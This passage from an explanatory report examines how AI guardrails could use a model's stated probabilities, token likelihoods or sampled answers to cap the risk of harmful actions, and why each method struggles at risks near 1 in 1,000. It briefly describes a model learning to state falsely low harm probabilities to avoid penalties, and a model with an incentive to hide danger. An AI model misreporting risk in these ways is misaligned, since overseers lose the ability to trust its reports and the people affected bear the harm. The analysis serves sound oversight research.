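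Published rules for models' behaviour help only a little with distinguishing small risks. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, also says models should express uncertainty where it matters to the user, but in ordinary language unless someone requests numbers. A model could follow both rules in conversation and still be unable to distinguish a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.5%.

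Researchers can check a stated probability without waiting for outcomes, but they have mostly tried this on larger probabilities. Potash's questions had correct answers between 10% and 90%, and the residuals are calculated with anything below 1% counted as 1%, so they can't detect a tenfold error around 1 in 1,000. In Smolin and Wilder's tests of whether models act on their stated probabilities, the lowest threshold was 5%, fifty times the limit of 1 in 1,000 here. Both methods could be used with smaller probabilities. For example, a company could ask whether the model would install the patch if an outage were 999 times as bad as a needless delay.

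Training the model on the guardrail's decisions could make its stated probabilities of harm unreliable. If developers penalise the model whenever a user complains about a blocked action, it can reduce the penalty by stating lower probabilities, and harms that occur at a rate of a few in 1,000 may be too rare to correct this. Coherence checks wouldn't detect the misreporting if the false probabilities were consistent with each other.

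### Token likelihood as a harm limit

A company could instead ask "Will this action cause harm?" and use the likelihood the model assigns to "Yes". This likelihood can be very small without being rounded, but the company needs access to the model's likelihoods. The question's wording matters even more when the probabilities are this small. In Li and colleagues' test, the likelihoods of "yes" for a statement and its negation should have added up to 1, but the total was off by 0.29 on average. An error a hundredth of that size would be nearly three times the limit.

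A company could run the same check on the patch by asking both whether it is harmful and whether it is safe, and not rely on the reading if the answers conflict.

Training that rewards correct short answers is especially dangerous here because it makes small likelihoods even smaller. With the earlier example's penalty for moving away from the starting point, a credence of 1% in "Yes" becomes a likelihood of 0.05%. If the limit is 0.1%, the patch would pass at half the limit even though the model's credence was ten times the limit. Developers could correct for this if they knew how likelihood varies with credence, but they would need thousands of cases to estimate that at such low values.

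### Sampled frequency as a harm limit

Counting "Yes" answers works with any model that outsiders can query repeatedly. But for each proposed action, a company would need about 3,000 runs without a "Yes" to show that the model gives that answer less than once in 1,000 runs. The result would also depend on the temperature. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.1% at a temperature of 1, its probability is about 3% at a temperature of 2 and one in a million at 0.5.

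Even after 3,000 runs, the company might know little about how risky the patch is. A model that always gives the more likely answer will output "No" every time, whether the risk is 0.01% or 40%, and so will a model with an incentive to hide the danger.

The Explainer averages the Predictor's probabilities over sampled explanations instead of counting repeated answers. This method can also miss rare harms. If there is a 0.2% chance that the backups are broken, and a 50% chance of harm if they are, this possibility alone brings the probability of harm to the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the Explainer draws explanations at random in proportion to their probability, a hundred draws will miss the broken backups 82% of the time. A deliberate search for the most dangerous plausible explanation, as in the 2024 paper, would be more likely to find them, but Bengio and colleagues list doing that search efficiently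 as an unsolved problem.
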